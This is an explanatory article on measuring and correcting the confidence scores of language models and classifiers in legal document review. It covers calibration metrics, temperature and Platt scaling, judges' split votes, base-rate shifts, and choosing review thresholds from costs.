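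To measure agreement among samples, the user asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on. If eight of ten answers are "privileged", the score is 0.8. This method also needs only the text of the answers, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. Like dropout passes, the samples all come from one trained model and can repeat the same mistake. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect calibrated agreement when a model can anticipate its answer before writing it. The theory also predicts that calibration can fail on hard problems that the model has to reason through.

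A trained scorer learns from answers that people or software have already marked right or wrong. If the language model is open, the scorer can use the model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers inside the network after it has processed the document and the answer. If the model is closed, the scorer can use only the text.

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, built a scorer that needs only token probabilities and the few labelled examples that users often include in a prompt. The language model predicts the label of each example from the examples before it. The scorer compares these predictions with the true labels and uses the results to adjust the confidence of the final answer. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three models and ten tasks, then applied it to other models and tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the expected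 calibration error (ECE) from 12.2% to 4.5%. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. The new tasks included detecting toxic comments and answering medical questions, but no legal work.

| Score | Access needed | Labelled data needed to produce it | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | None | Almost none |
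| Stated confidence | Text only | None | Almost none, or one more call |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | None | One full answer per sample |
| Trained scorer | Hidden state, token probabilities or text | From a few examples in the prompt to tens of thousands of marked answers | One small model |

With any of the four, the firm still needs labelled cases to choose a review threshold and measure how many errors escape.

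### Labels written after an explanation

Users often ask the model to explain its reasoning before giving a label, because a lawyer can read the explanation and because reasoning tends to improve accuracy. However, this makes the label's token probability a much less useful guide to whether the label is right, because the probability then measures how well the label fits the explanation. If the explanation ends with "the sender is asking counsel for legal advice, so the email is privileged", the model will give the label "privileged" a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning is wrong.

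The difference is clearer in symbols. Let $r$ be an explanation the model might write. The model's overall probability for a label is an average over all possible explanations:

$$P(\ell \mid x)=\sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\ell \mid x, r)$$

When a model writes an explanation before its label, a single run gives the label's probability for that explanation only. Suppose the explanation favours "privileged" in seven of ten runs and "not privileged" in the other three, and the label that follows from it always has a probability of 0.99. Each run looks 99% certain, but the average probability of "privileged" over the ten runs is about 0.70. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal uncertainty that the label's probability in a single run does not show, provided that the explanations vary.

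In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied confidence scores from three sizes of Qwen3, an open model. They conclude that the label token only restates a decision already present in the reasoning and carries no information about confidence. The smallest model gave most of its predictions a probability near 1. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers made the models more accurate but left their probabilities bunched near 1.

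Training the models to write the label directly, without reasoning, worked much better for calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues used 500 labelled examples from a content moderation dataset, in which the model marks prompts as safe or unsafe. The largest model's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.1%, and its ECE fell from 17.3% to 3.9%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy slightly more, to 88.8%, but left the ECE at 10.7%. A firm with an open model and a few hundred labelled documents could try the same approach and ask for an explanation in a separate call.

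Another option is to average the token probabilities over the whole response. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, using maths questions where the model reasons first and then gives a number. Averaging over the reasoning and the answer gave a lower ECE than using the answer alone for every combination of model and dataset, although some margins of error overlapped. Wrong solutions tend to contain slightly less probable tokens, and these small differences add up.

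Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found the opposite with answers to reading questions. When they compared pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher token probability in 80% of pairs, but this fell to 64% when the probability was averaged over everything the model wrote. The order of the output probably explains much of the difference. Their model wrote its short answer before the explanation, so the answer's probability still reflected the model's uncertainty, and the later text mostly added noise.

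### Label probabilities on contracts

Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, tested ten open language models on a contract-checking task. Their intended users were government inspectorates, which handle confidential documents and so prefer models that run on their own machines. Given a contract and a statement about it, each model classified the statement as entailed by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. The test set paired 123 contracts with 17 statements each, for a total of 2,091 pairs.

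The best model, Gemma-4 26B, was right on 81.2% of the pairs, and the worst on 57.5%. ("26B" means about 26 billion parameters.) A much smaller BERT-based classifier trained on labelled contracts reached 86.9%. Answering "entailment" every time would have scored 46.3%. Neither Gemma-4 26B nor the trained classifier was good at finding contradictions, but Gemma-4 26B did better, with an F1 score of 44 out of 100 compared with the classifier's 36.

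Baratov and colleagues then checked whether the label's token probability was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They ran each model three times, tested each of the three true labels separately, and counted a difference as reliable only if it was statistically significant in all three runs. Only two models passed on every label, the small Gemma-4 E2B and E4B. Four others passed on one or two labels, and the remaining four, including Gemma-4 26B, passed on none.

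The published effect sizes can be converted into the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer's label had the higher probability. That share was about 69% to 79% for E2B and 64% to 89% for E4B, depending on the label and run. The probabilities are therefore useful, but they are far from separating right and wrong answers cleanly. A test that fails to find a difference doesn't prove that a model's probabilities are worthless, because an accurate model makes fewer errors to compare and contradictions are rare in this dataset. When the contract didn't mention the statement, Gemma-4 26B showed a strong difference between right and wrong answers in one run and weak differences in the other two.

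All the models that used the standard output format, including E2B and E4B, wrote an explanation before the label. Putting the label last therefore can't be the whole reason most models failed. Baratov and colleagues found no pattern by model size or family. Averaging over the whole response separated right from wrong answers for Gemma-4 26B when the contract entailed the statement, but not for the other two labels. For E2B on the same entailment pairs, wrong answers tended to have the higher average.

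The two exceptions also made more mistakes. E4B was right on 74.6% of the pairs and made about 531 errors, compared with about 393 for Gemma-4 26B. Lawyers reviewing E4B's uncertain predictions would have to find about 138 errors to match Gemma-4 26B without review. Whether E4B's better score makes up for the extra errors depends on how many predictions the firm can have lawyers review.

### Automating reading questions

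Alves and Vermeersch measured how much work each kind of score could automate at a fixed accuracy. About 98% of their 10,705 test questions came from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a short phrase in a given passage. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. None of the questions involved legal work. One small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, answered all the questions and got 81% right.

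Their best scorer simply gives a weight to each of the 2,304 numbers in the model's hidden state after the last token of the answer and combines them into one probability. They trained it on about 75,000 answers that software had marked right or wrong. The table shows coverage at three accuracy targets for the automated answers.

| Score | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
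| Trained scorer, hidden state | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Trained scorer, text only (random forest) | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability of the answer | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Second call judging the answer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the 95% target, the hidden-state scorer sends 38% of the answers to human review, including about 84% of the model's errors. The errors it misses make up about 3% of all answers. The text-only scorer and the token probability have reasonable coverage at the 90% target but lose most of it at 95%, because too many wrong answers receive their highest scores.

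The zero for stated confidence arose because the model used only eight different values across all 10,705 answers, and nearly all the answers shared one of them. A threshold can only accept or reject that large group as a whole. A threshold of 0.5 accepted almost everything, and the accepted answers were only 82% right, barely better than with no selection. No other threshold reached 90%. The stated values still had one of the lowest calibration errors in the study, 0.07, because they clustered near the model's overall accuracy.

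This result may not hold for larger models. Alves and Vermeersch note that the stated scores reflect only one small model's ability to rate its own answers. In the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Still, a firm should count how many distinct confidence values a model gives before building a review rule on them.

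On six other sets of reading questions, where the language model was right 65% of the time, the trained scorer automated only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, even with a threshold chosen on those same answers. No other score automated more than 0.4%. The training labels could also be expensive in legal work. Software can mark a SQuAD answer by comparing it with a reference phrase, but usually only a lawyer can say whether an email is privileged. At $5 per document, the figure Oard and colleagues' experts gave for privilege review, 75,000 labels would cost $375,000. A scorer this simple might need far fewer labels, but the firm would have to test that.

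### Stated confidence on legal questions

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked three chatbots to decide 60 scenarios in Indian contract law. In early 2026, they tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Perplexity's free service and Meta AI through WhatsApp. They based the scenarios on established cases but removed names and dates so that the chatbots couldn't simply recognise them. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

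John and colleagues count a wrong verdict as a high-confidence error when the chatbot's stated confidence is 9 or 10. Their high-confidence error rate is the number of these errors divided by all 60 scenarios, including those the chatbot got right. They also report the total number of errors, so the last column can show the share of errors that a simple review rule would have caught by sending every answer with a confidence below 9 to a lawyer.

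| Chatbot | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | Errors caught by review below 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 36% |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 43% |

Sending verdicts with confidence scores below 9 to lawyers would have caught none of Meta AI's errors, because all of them came with high confidence. It would also have missed more than half of ChatGPT's errors. The paper doesn't report how many correct verdicts scored below 9, so the lawyers' workload is unknown.

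All three chatbots did worst on the ten scenarios about specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract. India reformed the law on this remedy in 2018. In one scenario, a buyer replaced a defaulting seller without notice and sued for the cost. The law requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity's answer gave a seven-day period that does not exist. In another, Meta AI's answer had a confidence of 10 and described a question as settled, although the Supreme Court had recalled the ruling that settled it.

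The rates are imprecise because the sample is small. For ChatGPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 16%. John and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have raised the chatbots' stated confidence, because it told each one to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. A firm that uses stated confidence to decide which predictions to review would do better to allow "uncertain" as an answer.

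Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on analytical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. These are logic puzzles that need no legal knowledge, such as working out which students can give a report on which day. They started with 230 questions but kept only the 86 for which every model gave a usable response. The models averaged 58.6% accuracy and about 84% stated confidence.

The average combines two groups of models. Four answered at least 95% of the questions correctly. The other seven answered only 29% to 45% correctly, but their average stated confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both had an average stated confidence of about 81%, yet o3 was right 97% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 only 42%. These models are now old, but the comparison shows why a confidence threshold set for one model may be badly wrong for another.

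### "Borderline" labels in review software

Commercial review tools often give lawyers a category instead of a probability. Relativity's aiR Review, a tool for reviewing litigation documents, uses a language model to score each document's relevance. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* lists the scores as 4 for highly relevant, 3 for relevant, 2 for borderline relevant, 1 for not relevant and 0 for junk or highly not relevant. Each prediction comes with a rationale and a counterargument, and borderline and relevant documents should also have quotations from the text.

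A relevance score out of 4 is ordinal, meaning it ranks documents without fixing the distance between levels. A score of 2 doesn't mean a 50% chance of relevance, and the step from 1 to 2 needn't equal the step from 3 to 4. The score also mixes how relevant a document is with how certain the prediction is. Two emails could reasonably both get a 2 for different reasons. One may be clearly but only slightly relevant because it mentions the disputed contract once, in passing. The other may be crucial if "the project" refers to the disputed deal and irrelevant if it doesn't.

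A firm can estimate how often documents with each score are relevant by having lawyers read a sample. If they find that 70 of 200 documents with a score of 2 are relevant, the estimate for that score is 35%. This estimate applies only to that collection and prompt, and could be much lower in a case with fewer relevant documents.

Sending only the borderline documents to lawyers can miss others that need review. Relativity warns that scores can change when the user runs the same analysis again, typically to an adjacent level, such as from 1 to 2. A document can therefore enter or leave the review pile by chance. Documents that the tool could not analyse properly get a score of −1, including those where it flags a quotation as possibly not coming from the text. In that case, the −1 replaces the original score, even if that was a 4. A review rule needs to include documents scored −1 explicitly.

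Relativity's privilege tool uses "borderline" differently. Relativity's *Prioritize documents for review* defines borderline documents as those predicted to be privileged whose status the tool could not determine without outside context, and says lawyers should give them the most scrutiny. It describes no borderline category for documents predicted not privileged, where a mistake could hand a confidential document to the opponent. To reduce that risk, Relativity designed the tool to over-predict privilege, and it estimates that the tool finds more than 99% of privileged documents. It still advises users to check a sample of the documents predicted not privileged.

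## Checking and correcting the probabilities

To check whether predictions scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time, a firm has to compare the scores with known answers on held-out cases, which are labelled cases not used to train the classifier. These cases should be a random sample of the kind of collection the firm plans to review.

### Building a reliability table

Suppose a privilege classifier scores 200 held-out emails that lawyers have already labelled and, for simplicity, uses only three levels of confidence. Real scores vary continuously, so in practice one sorts them into ranges, or bins, and averages the confidence in each.

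| Confidence | Emails | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The classifier is right on 149 of the 200 emails (74.5%), and it is overconfident at every confidence level. A reliability diagram plots the same accuracy figures against confidence, so a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal.

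The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

For the 200 emails, this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, so confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average.

The Brier score needs no bins. With $p_i$ as the score for "privileged" and $y_i$ as 1 for a privileged email and 0 for any other, it is:

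$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A correct prediction made at 0.95 confidence adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The three rows of the table add 13.75, 13.20 and 10.00, so the Brier score is 36.95 / 200, or about 0.185. The 15 errors made at 0.95 confidence are only 7.5% of the emails but contribute 37% of the total.

The Brier score mixes calibration with the classifier's ability to tell cases apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives a standard way to separate the two. With $w_m$ as a bin's share of the predictions, $c_m$ as its confidence and $a_m$ as its accuracy:

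$$\text{Brier}=\sum_m w_m(c_m-a_m)^2+\sum_m w_m\,a_m(1-a_m)$$

For the emails, the first term is 0.0085 and the second is about 0.176. Correcting the probabilities can remove only the first term. To reduce the second, the firm needs a classifier that better separates privileged emails from the others.

Small bins make all these figures unreliable. With 40 emails and an accuracy near 0.55, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so the gap in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. The ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because it counts every chance deviation as a positive gap.

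### What ECE hides

Suppose the classifier labelled 70 of the 100 emails with a confidence of 0.95 as "not privileged" and the other 30 as "privileged", and was right on 56 of the first group and 29 of the second. The "privileged" predictions are then about as reliable as their scores imply, but 20% of the "not privileged" predictions are wrong, four times the stated 5%. Those 14 emails would go to the opponent, which would cost $8,400 if each disclosure costs $600, the figure from Oard and colleagues' first expert. The ECE does not show that nearly all the confident errors are of the expensive kind. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) describes this as a general drawback of averaged measures, which cannot detect differences between subsets of the data. A firm should therefore build a separate table for each predicted label and, for ECtHR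 cases, for each article.

Wide bins can also hide errors at the extremes. Suppose the top bin holds 1,000 predictions, half with a confidence of 0.94 and half with 0.998. The classifier is right on 485 of the 500 predictions at 0.94 and 484 of the 500 at 0.998. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.969, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But a confidence of 0.998 implies one error in 500 predictions, and the classifier made 16. Bins in the top range need to be narrow, especially for privilege, where the choice between reviewing an email and producing it unread can depend on whether the chance of privilege is 1% or 0.5%.

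A low ECE doesn't show that the scores are useful. If the email classifier gave every label a confidence of 0.745, its ECE would fall to zero even though the scores had become less useful. Its Brier score would correctly reflect the change by rising from 0.185 to 0.190. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *CalArena* to argue that researchers should judge a correction by how much it improves the Brier score. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, whose confidence scores can bunch near the model's overall accuracy, as they did in Alves and Vermeersch's reading test.

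### Temperature scaling

Neural networks often become overconfident during training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. The paper shows this in an image classifier whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse.

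Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score $z$ by one number, the temperature $T$, before the logistic function turns it into a probability:

$$p_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 and 1. The network stays the same. To choose $T$, one tries different values on held-out cases and keeps the value with the lowest log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the true label).

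The best temperature for the 200 emails is about 1.7. It changes the three confidence levels to 0.85, 0.69 and 0.56, very close to the accuracies in the table. The ECE falls from 9% to about 0.4%, and the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.176.

However, the correction treats both labels alike. It assigns a confidence of 0.85 to both the 70 confident "not privileged" predictions, of which 80% are right, and the 30 confident "privileged" predictions, of which 97% are right. Platt scaling, an older method, can correct the two labels differently because it replaces $z/T$ with $az+b$, where $b$ shifts all scores in one direction. With $a$ = 0.81 and $b$ = 0.99, both groups would get the right probabilities.

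#### A temperature of 5.5

Much larger corrections occur in legal work. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, trained a classifier on ECtHR cases three times and got temperatures of 5.5, 5.8 and 5.5. At 5.5, a raw probability of 0.97 changes as follows:

1. The raw score is ln(0.97 / 0.03), or about 3.48.
2. Dividing by 5.5 gives about 0.63.
3. The logistic function turns 0.63 into about 0.65.

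A temperature of 5.5 reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction at 0.97 from 3.51 to 1.06, but increases the penalty for a right one from 0.03 to 0.43. For predictions at that level, this lowers the total penalty only if more than about 14% of them are wrong. A fitted temperature of 5.5 therefore implies that the classifier made many confident errors on the cases used to fit the temperature.

Reversing the same calculation shows that a review band from 0.35 to 0.65 in corrected probabilities covers raw scores from about 0.03 to 0.97. The table shows five predictions before and after the correction.

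| Raw score | Corrected score | Raw score in band 0.35–0.65? | Corrected score in band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.33 | No | No |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | No | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.51 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | No | No |

With a fixed band, temperature scaling raises the number of flagged predictions from one to three. But a firm with time to review only two would choose the ones with raw scores of 0.55 and 0.20, because they are closest to 0.5 both before and after scaling. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't help a firm with a fixed review quota choose which predictions to review, though it does give a better estimate of how many errors remain in the predictions it doesn't review.

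Scaling with a single temperature keeps yes-or-no scores in the same order of confidence. With three or more labels, scaling can change which of two texts has the lower top probability. The order can also change if each article of the Convention has its own temperature and all articles share one review quota. A Platt shift changes the order too, because it moves some scores towards 0.5 and others away from it.

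Sharing one temperature across articles is risky when some violations are rare. A temperature of 5.5 turns a score of 0.01 into 0.30, which is far too high for an article that the court finds violated in fewer than 1% of cases. Such an article needs its own correction, including a shift.

#### Isotonic regression and the evidence for each method

Isotonic regression replaces the smooth curve with steps fitted to the held-out cases. The corrected probability never falls as the raw score rises. Suppose four groups of 50 emails, in order of raw score, are 10%, 30%, 20% and 70% privileged. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 25%. Isotonic regression can correct irregular errors that a single temperature cannot, but it needs more data and leaves many emails with identical scores, which makes it harder to fill a review quota.

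Guo and colleagues tested both methods on four text datasets. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 8.0% to 4.1% on newsgroup posts, from 6.6% to 1.8% on film reviews labelled positive or negative, and from 6.7% to 2.6% on film reviews with a five-way rating. On Reuters news stories, where the ECE was already low at 0.85%, it rose slightly. Isotonic regression did better than temperature scaling on both film-review tasks and worse on the other two datasets.

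Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments with dozens of methods. On yes-or-no tasks, smooth logistic corrections, including Platt scaling on raw scores, did best on average. Isotonic regression with sloping lines joining the steps did better than the standard version. Methods that replace scores with bin averages often reduced the ECE but made the predictions worse overall. On the largest group of yes-or-no tasks, no method was consistently better than leaving the scores unchanged. The experiments used tabular data and images, so they don't show which correction works best on legal text.

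A correction can also make the probabilities worse if the firm fits it on too few cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) fitted temperatures for a model that judges other models' answers, using 64 labelled judgments for one task and 32 for each of two others. On new cases, the log loss worsened on two tasks (from 0.192 to 0.216 and from 0.449 to 0.475) and improved on the third (from 0.496 to 0.304). The firm should therefore fit the correction on one part of the held-out cases and build the reliability table from another.

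An unusually high temperature is a warning that a model's confidence may carry little information. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), several temperatures reached the highest value the search allowed, for models whose confidence had this problem. The correction flattened their probabilities, which brought them closer to the models' actual accuracy but made them no more useful for choosing which predictions to review.

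### Cases where judges disagree

So far, we have treated each case as having one right label. ECtHR judges often hear cases in chambers of seven or in a Grand Chamber of 17, and they decide by majority. Xu and colleagues collected the votes on each article that applicants alleged the state had breached. The judges split on about 7% of the 17,604 case-article pairs. In about 60% of the divided seven-judge votes, only one judge dissented.

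The classifier used a legal version of BERT and received the facts and the articles allegedly violated. The table shows its expected calibration error (ECE) on the test set before and after temperature scaling. It also shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the score for "violation" and the share of judges who voted for a violation.

| | All 1,575 pairs | 1,463 unanimous | 112 split |
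|---|---|---|---|
| ECE before scaling | 23.8% | 23.3% | 29.9% |
| ECE after scaling | 3.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Distance from votes before | 26.2 | 25.1 | 41.0 |
| Distance from votes after | 36.6 | 37.2 | 28.3 |

Scaling the scores with a single temperature removed most of the miscalibration. The remaining expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on split votes, but part of that difference probably comes from the small sample. If the corrected scores were spread evenly across three bins and the predictions were right two-thirds of the time, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would average an ECE of about 6% on samples of 112 pairs, compared with less than 2% on samples of 1,575.

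Scaling also moved the scores further from the judges' votes overall. When all seven judges find a violation, a score of 0.97 is 3 percentage points from their vote, while the corrected score of 0.65 is 35 points away. The lower score is more appropriate because the classifier is often wrong, even on cases where the judges all agreed. On split votes the average distance fell, but Xu and colleagues don't count this as better agreement with the judges. They describe the temperature as overly aggressive and think it may have reduced the distance only by making the scores more uniform.

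Split cases were harder for both the judges and the classifier. Its F1 score, counting only alleged articles, was 69.3 out of 100 on unanimous pairs and 53.7 on split ones. Xu and colleagues also measured difficulty by how much the text of a case increased the probability of the correct label, compared with a model that received no text. On average, the text raised that probability for unanimous pairs and slightly lowered it for split ones.

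Among the split votes, however, the difficulty measure barely tracked how divided the judges were. The correlation was −0.068 and not statistically significant (p = 0.48). The test had limited power because there were only 112 pairs, and most of them probably had a single dissenter, so the level of disagreement varied little. Still, the result gives firms no evidence that the measure can identify the most contested cases for lawyers to review.

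#### What a probability means after a split vote

Suppose a chamber finds a violation by four votes to three. There are at least three reasonable numbers for this case:

- The recorded outcome is a violation, so someone who scores the classifier against outcomes treats the answer as 1.
- The share of judges who voted for a violation is 4/7, or 0.57.
- If seven new judges each had a 4/7 chance of finding a violation and voted independently, their majority would do so with a probability of about 0.65.

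*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) shows how the first two conflict. For each pair of sentences in its data, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. An imaginary classifier that reproduced their votes exactly would be 100% accurate, because it would always rank the majority label first. But its confidence would often be much lower, giving it an ECE of 25%. Temperature scaling reduced an ordinary trained classifier's ECE from 14% to 3%, but reduced its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22.

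Baan and colleagues conclude that the majority label is a poor target for calibration when people inherently disagree. Their argument is weaker for courts, because the majority's decision binds the parties. An applicant's lawyer who wants to know how often the court finds a violation in cases scored 0.65 needs a probability calibrated to outcomes. Vote shares are more useful for deciding whether a case deserves legal argument or an appeal, and for checking labels supplied by a few annotators. The firm has to choose between outcomes and vote shares before it measures calibration.

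*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) found that temperatures fitted to majority labels were too low to match human votes in all nine tests. For language models, the best temperature for matching the votes was about 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the fitted temperature. Isotonic regression had the same problem. But in the ECtHR study, the temperature fitted to outcomes was too high to match the votes overall. This is probably because Dogah's language data were sentence pairs chosen because people disagreed about them, whereas 93% of the ECtHR votes were unanimous.

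### When the base rate changes

A classifier can be calibrated on its held-out cases and still give wrong probabilities elsewhere, because its scores partly reflect the base rate in the training data. In the version of the ECtHR data that Saka used, the court found at least one violation in 89.8% of the training cases. If a text gave no information about the outcome, a calibrated model would give it a score of 0.898. In a collection where half the cases are violations, that text should get a score of 0.5.

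The usual correction works with odds, which are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of no violation. With $b$ as the old base rate and $q$ as the new one:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{q/(1-q)}{b/(1-b)}$$

The odds are 0.898 / 0.102, or about 8.80, at a base rate of 89.8%, and 1 at a base rate of 50%. Moving from the first collection to the second therefore means dividing each score's odds by 8.80.

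| Old score | Old odds | New odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.898 | 8.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 19.00 | 2.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.97 | 32.33 | 3.67 | 0.79 |

The correction keeps the scores in the same order, but it changes the prediction for the case scored 0.80 from "violation" to "no violation". It also changes which prediction is least confident, so a lawyer with time for one case would review the 0.898 case instead of the 0.80 case. Unlike temperature scaling, a base-rate correction therefore affects which cases a fixed quota selects.

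Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, sets out the assumption behind this formula, known as label shift. The share of violations may differ between the two collections, but cases with a violation must look the same in both, and so must cases without one. This assumption may fail when a legal-aid group applies a model trained on court judgments to new complaints. Many complaints are too weak to reach a judgment, so the complaints without a violation would differ from the "no violation" cases in the training data. Tasche also shows that knowing the new base rate isn't enough to determine the correct probabilities. For example, multiplying all scores by a constant could produce the same average as the formula but different scores for individual cases. The group still needs some labelled cases from the new collection to see whether the formula fits.

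The correction can also enlarge existing errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the correction leaves an error the same size in log-odds but may make it larger or smaller in probability. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.95 to a group of cases in which 89.8% are violations, an error of about 5 percentage points. After the correction to a base rate of 50%, the score is 0.68 but should be 0.50, an error of 18 points.

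Temperature scaling should therefore come first. *PaperScorer* (2026), which predicts whether conferences accept research papers, uses this order for a model trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. It divides the model's log-odds by the temperature, then adds the log-odds of the real acceptance rate. When the evidence is weak, the score is then close to the real acceptance rate instead of 0.5, which also avoids the problem with rare violations described above.

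### Nine paragraphs and one prior

The same odds can give badly wrong results when a system uses them to combine evidence. In Saka's test case 858, the paternity claim described earlier, mostly high paragraph scores produced a low probability.

The calculation starts with the prior odds of 8.80 and, for each paragraph, multiplies by that paragraph's odds divided by 8.80. This is correct if the paragraphs are independent evidence and each score is a calibrated probability that already includes the 89.8% base rate. The table shows Claude Opus 4.8's scores and the resulting factors.

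| Paragraph | Score | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 3.67 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 3.67 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 1.31 |

The product of the nine factors is about 0.0156. Multiplying by 8.80 gives odds of 0.137, or a probability of 0.121, even though the case was a violation. The plain mean of the nine scores is 0.791, and Claude's probability for the case as a whole was 0.70.

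The first paragraph gives background about the applicant, and Claude's score of 0.56 probably meant that the paragraph pointed toward neither outcome. Because 0.56 is far below the court's base rate of 0.898, the formula divides the odds by about seven. Saka had told the models to use the full range from 0 to 1, and nothing suggests that their paragraph scores included the base rate, but the calculation removes it nine times and puts it back once.

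A neutral prior of 50% would not have solved the problem, because the same nine scores would then give odds of about five million to one in favour of a violation. The direction is right, but no lawyer should be that certain after reading nine paragraphs of one story. The paragraphs describe the same events, so treating them as independent counts much of the evidence several times. Saka's better version divides each paragraph's weight by three, the square root of the number of paragraphs, and gives a probability of 0.688.

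Across the balanced sample of 200 cases, the combined method had much worse calibration than the models' own probabilities.

| | Claude Opus 4.8: ECE | Brier score | GPT-5.5: ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| Combined evidence | 0.457 | 0.451 | 0.463 | 0.453 |
| Mean of paragraph scores | 0.160 | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.212 |

Giving every case in a balanced sample a probability of 0.5 requires no knowledge of the cases and produces a Brier score of 0.25. The combined scores did far worse than this. For Claude, however, they still ranked violations above other cases almost as well as its own probabilities did. In pairs of one violation and one other case, the violation had the higher combined score 82% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude's own probability.

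Saka attributes the damage to the high prior pulling probabilities towards "violation", although in case 858 the pull went the other way. The combined method in this comparison also included Dempster–Shafer fusion, another rule for merging evidence, so the repeated use of the prior may not explain all of the damage. Saka reports that recalibrating the fused score removes nearly all of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the diagram showing this uses the same cases to fit and test the correction.

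## Choosing the review band from costs and reviewer time

Once the probabilities are calibrated, a firm can calculate its review band from the cost of reviewing a text and the cost of a wrong label.

### One price for every error

Suppose each review costs $r$, each wrong label costs $K$, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If a text has a calibrated probability $s$ of carrying the label, the classifier's prediction is wrong with probability min(s, 1 − s). Leaving the prediction alone therefore costs $K$ times that probability on average, and review is cheaper when:

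$$\min(s,\,1-s) > \frac{r}{K}$$

The review band runs from $r/K$ to $1-r/K$, where $r$ is the cost of a review and $K$ is the cost of an error. With $5 reviews and $100 errors, it is 0.05 to 0.95. A prediction at 0.93 has a 7% chance of being wrong, so leaving it unreviewed has an expected cost of $7, and it is worth paying $5 to review it. At 0.97 the expected cost is only $3, so a review isn't worth it. The band of 0.45 to 0.55 in BayesJudge is right only if an error costs about 2.2 times as much as a review. If an error costs less than twice as much as a review, no prediction is worth reviewing, because a prediction between two labels is never more than 50% likely to be wrong.

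This is Chow's 1970 rule in its two-label form, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets it out. The rule depends only on which side of each limit the probability falls on. If the upper limit is 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A firm should therefore check calibration most carefully near its two limits.

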